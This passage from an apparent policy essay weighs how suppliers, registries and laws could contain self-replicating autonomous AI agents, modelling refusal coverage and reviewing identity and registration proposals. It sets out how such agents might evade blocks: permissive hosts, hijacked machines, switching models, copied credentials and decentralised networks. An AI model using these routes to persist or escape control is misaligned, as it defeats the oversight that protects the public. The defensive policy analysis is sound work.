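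Suppose a copy lasts 30 days, applies to one supplier a day and starts a successor each time one accepts. With 90% coverage it would leave three successors on average and the population would grow, while with 99% coverage it would leave 0.3 and the population would shrink. The population would hold steady at about 96.7% coverage. If every supplier made new customers wait three days and the copy could apply to only one at a time, it would make ten applications, and 90% coverage would hold the population steady.

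These calculations assume that suppliers accept or refuse agents independently of one another. Often they don't, and this sometimes helps the defenders. If all suppliers used the same check and it caught 90% of agents, an agent would have a 10% chance of success however many suppliers it tried, because failing once would mean failing everywhere. But an agent that learned to pass the check could then use any of the suppliers.

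Suppliers can also share what they learn about particular agents. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a joint public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, according to the AI-written blog post *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026). Such a body could warn every supplier once one of them had refused an agent. It would need long-term funding because, like the original group, it would have to keep working for as long as the threat lasted.

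The same few suppliers may also accept every agent. If 18 of 20 hosting companies always refuse and two always accept, an agent that tries ten different companies at random will find at least one of the two about 76% of the time. It can then tell its copies which company to use, and they will succeed on their first attempt. Stricter checks at the other 18 would not help, because those companies already refuse every agent. Defenders would do better to pressure the two that accept, much as Visa pressured banks by threatening to fine those that served spam sellers.

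A population of AI copies that depends on two careless companies is at least easier to watch. Investigators could examine those companies' customers closely, and a court order against either company could remove many copies at once.

### Whether partial suppression makes agents harder to stop

Some people object that a block that removes only some agents could be worse than no block at all. The survivors would be those best at avoiding it, and their copies would inherit whatever had helped them. People usually compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic.

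Good evidence supports part of this objection. The drug maraviroc suppressed the HIV that used one receptor, but a minority that used another receptor continued to grow. When defenders blocked the domain names used by the Conficker worm, its author made it generate far more. Some pharmacies that survived the action against their bank accounts had learned to screen out investigators' orders.

HIV treatment also suggests a remedy, which is to use several controls together. The virus escaped maraviroc much less often in patients who were also taking other strong drugs, because a variant that escapes one drug usually can't escape several at once.

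Suppose there are 10,000 copies of an agent. One in a thousand can manage without its model provider and, independently, one in a thousand can manage without its payment system. If defenders block only the provider, about ten copies survive. Those ten can grow into a new population that no longer needs the provider, and some of its members will also survive a later block on payments. If defenders use both blocks at once, only one copy in a million can survive, so there is about a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 does.

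Combining two controls works only if an agent's ability to get past one is unrelated to its ability to get past the other. An agent that runs its own model on hijacked machines avoids model providers, payment systems and checks on cloud customers, so combining those three controls would not stop it. Defenders would have to add a control that affects hijacked machines, such as patching them or having internet providers quarantine them.

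Acting early also helps, because a small population is less likely to include a copy that can manage without the provider. The expected number of such copies would be 0.1 in a population of 100, compared with ten in a population of 10,000. The worst approach would be to let the population grow large, block one dependency, and stop once the number of copies had fallen.

Avoiding a block can also make an agent weaker, as the hepatitis C virus became weaker when it adapted to alisporivir. For example, an agent with $2,700 could divide it among 100 copies so that freezing one wallet would lock up only 1% of the money. But each copy would then have $27, which is less than the $30 it needs to run for a day.

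Agents can plan and share what they learn, so they may adapt to a block faster than viruses do. For the same reason, holding back a block would not keep them from preparing for it. The risk of faster adaptation is therefore a good reason to prepare several controls in advance and use them together, rather than leave agents alone.

### Banning autonomous agents or registering them

A second objection is that a total ban would push agents into crime. Ball argues that some self-sovereign agents, which have no human owner, might do useful, lawful work. If no company could legally serve them, they would have to steal or deal with criminals. Ball argues that the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse in a similar way.

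Ball would instead give each agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. An agent working for a person would have to show whose it was, so that the person could be held responsible for its actions. An agent with no owner would have its own identifier, and if it committed crimes, companies could refuse to deal with it and authorities could freeze its assets. Lawful agents could keep trading, which would give them a reason to keep obeying the law.

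Ownerless agents would still face some limits. For example, they might be unable to buy houses or operate construction equipment unless a person took responsibility for them. Ball also wants people to remain free to speak anonymously online, but not to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Ball is very unsure how much lawful work and how much crime to expect from such agents.

Registration would work best for agents that prefer lawful work when they can get it. It would do little to stop an agent meant for fraud or released to cause damage, but it could help defenders find one. If most lawful agents had registered, an unregistered agent that tried to buy computing power would stand out. Suppliers can see the agents that pay them, but a ban would move some of those agents onto hijacked machines, whose owners usually can't see them.

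One reader rejected Ball's claim that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, and called it outrageous for people at AI companies to say so while continuing to build the technology. If companies and governments could prevent such agents from appearing, there would be less need to accommodate them. Ball's strongest evidence that prevention isn't possible is that some people already intend to release agents, and anyone can download an open-weight model for that purpose.

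Another reader pointed out that an identifier shows who is accountable but not whether a decision was right, and worried that people would confuse the two. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) similarly criticizes the wider effort to identify agents on the web, because knowing who an agent is doesn't tell a website whether to let it in. A newly registered agent would have no record to judge, so a supplier would still have to watch what it did.

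The historian Yuval Noah Harari has questioned whether anyone could punish an agent, since it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that Harari was responding to a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and run corporations. The objection also applies to Ball's plan, because freezing the assets of an agent with $900 in savings would stop it from paying its bills but would not compensate the victims of a large fraud.

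One answer, suggested by Qu and colleagues, is for the law to give an agent a limited legal identity, so that courts could fine it and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full legal personhood could protect the people behind a harmful agent, so they would also hold liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it. According to Hermes, CNAS also wants Congress to make those who release such agents liable for the harm.

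Requiring a bond for registration brings back the problem that registration was meant to solve. A $10,000 bond would equal 333 days of running costs for an agent that spends $30 a day. Few agents could afford it, and the rest would be in the same position as under a ban. Stricter conditions for registration give more agents a reason not to register.

Qu and colleagues also doubt that legal penalties would deter everyone, because some people release agents out of ideology or malice and may do so anonymously. This objection weakens the case for relying on liability, but it applies equally to a ban.

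### What an identifier would identify

Anyone who keeps a register of agents has to decide what counts as one agent. *Re: Announcing the 10-Year SSI Revision Project* (2025), a message to a web-standards mailing list, asks whether an agent's identity belongs to the model, to the running instance or to whoever gave it its first instructions. This is harder to decide for agents than for people, who each have one identity, because thousands of agents can start from the same model.

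Ball considers two of these options. An identifier for each running agent would let companies refuse one offender without affecting others, but the offender could start a copy and register it as a new agent. An identifier for the model family would prevent this. If enough agents based on one model committed crimes, companies could refuse all ownerless agents that used it. Ball thinks this collective punishment might encourage AI systems that do research at AI companies to make their successors better behaved. But it would also punish lawful agents for what others did, and an agent could avoid the punishment by switching models.

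A register could also record which agent started each copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a legally responsible person or company registers each agent when it first starts. If the agent starts others to help it, each gets its own entry under the parent's and can have no more authority than the parent. An agent would have to show a valid digital credential each time it sought computing power, payment or data from a participating organisation, and an unregistered copy would not have one.

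A file-copying agent might copy its parent's credential along with its other files. Storing the credential in a dedicated chip would prevent this on machines that have one. On other machines, a registry could look for the same credential in use in two places at once, much as a bank looks for a card used in two countries within an hour.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would leave hijacked machines to ordinary network security. It could still hinder agents that steal some resources and buy others. It would become more effective as more organisations took part, but less effective as people released more unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues therefore argue for requiring registration before such agents become common.

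Werbach's proposal, as summarised by Blycha and colleagues, has three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent a number that makes it visible to the legal system. The middle level records the agent's function and who is responsible for it, and gives that person some legal protection in return. The highest level adds a bond and an agreed way to settle disputes. The legal protection would give lawful operators a reason to register, but this incentive would not work for an agent that nobody admits to owning.

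### Who would enforce registration, and what exists so far

The companies that agents buy from would be the main enforcers. Cloud companies, model providers, payment processors and online marketplaces would all have to refuse agents without a valid registration. If only 90% of them took part, an agent could keep trying companies until it found one that didn't.

Companies would also have to check people, because an unregistered agent can pretend to be a human customer. Ball accepts that human users would need unique identifiers. A website might require only proof that customers are people, without identifying them. Even so, millions of lawful users would be burdened by checks meant to keep out a much smaller number of agents. Limiting the strictest checks to large purchases of computing power would reduce that burden, but would miss file-copying agents.

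Somebody also has to run the register. Ball thinks a start-up or non-profit could build it with help from government, since Americans distrust federal identification schemes. Blycha and colleagues want a registry that is independent of the companies that make and use agents, run by a government or a government-approved organisation.

Some agents would keep running even if a registry cancelled their registration. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that run on decentralised networks and hold their own cryptographic keys. No single party can override such a network, so no single party can override the agents running on it either. Cancelling their registration would still stop participating companies from dealing with them.

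By late 2026, most of this was still being planned. Companies already had software to identify agents internally and across companies, but Blycha and colleagues note that it can confirm an agent has technical permission to act without showing who is legally responsible. They found no digital identity law or scheme in force that covered AI agents. The European Union requires companies to register certain high-risk AI systems, but each register entry describes the system and its provider, and most agents probably fall outside the rule. A draft law presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October would let software have an electronic identity linked to its owner. The US standards agency NIST had begun work on identity for agents.

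Estonia announced the most prominent national plan in June. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan would extend the country's digital identity system to agents acting for users. An agent would have authority that a user had delegated to it but would not become a legal person, although some news reports described the plan as giving AI agents legal rights.

Private organisations were also working on how to identify agents. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, had joined a project to show websites who stands behind an agent. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) described similar efforts in September by GLEIF, which oversees identification codes for companies, and FIDO, which develops login standards. Agent identity was still a recurring problem at a meeting of the Internet Engineering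 Task Force in San Francisco, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

Nearly all these plans assume that a person or company is responsible for each agent. They could help a supplier recognise a lawful customer's agent, and a supplier that required proof of this could turn other agents away. But none of the official plans currently lets an ownerless agent register, even one that tries to follow Ball's rules. Several US states have also introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI.
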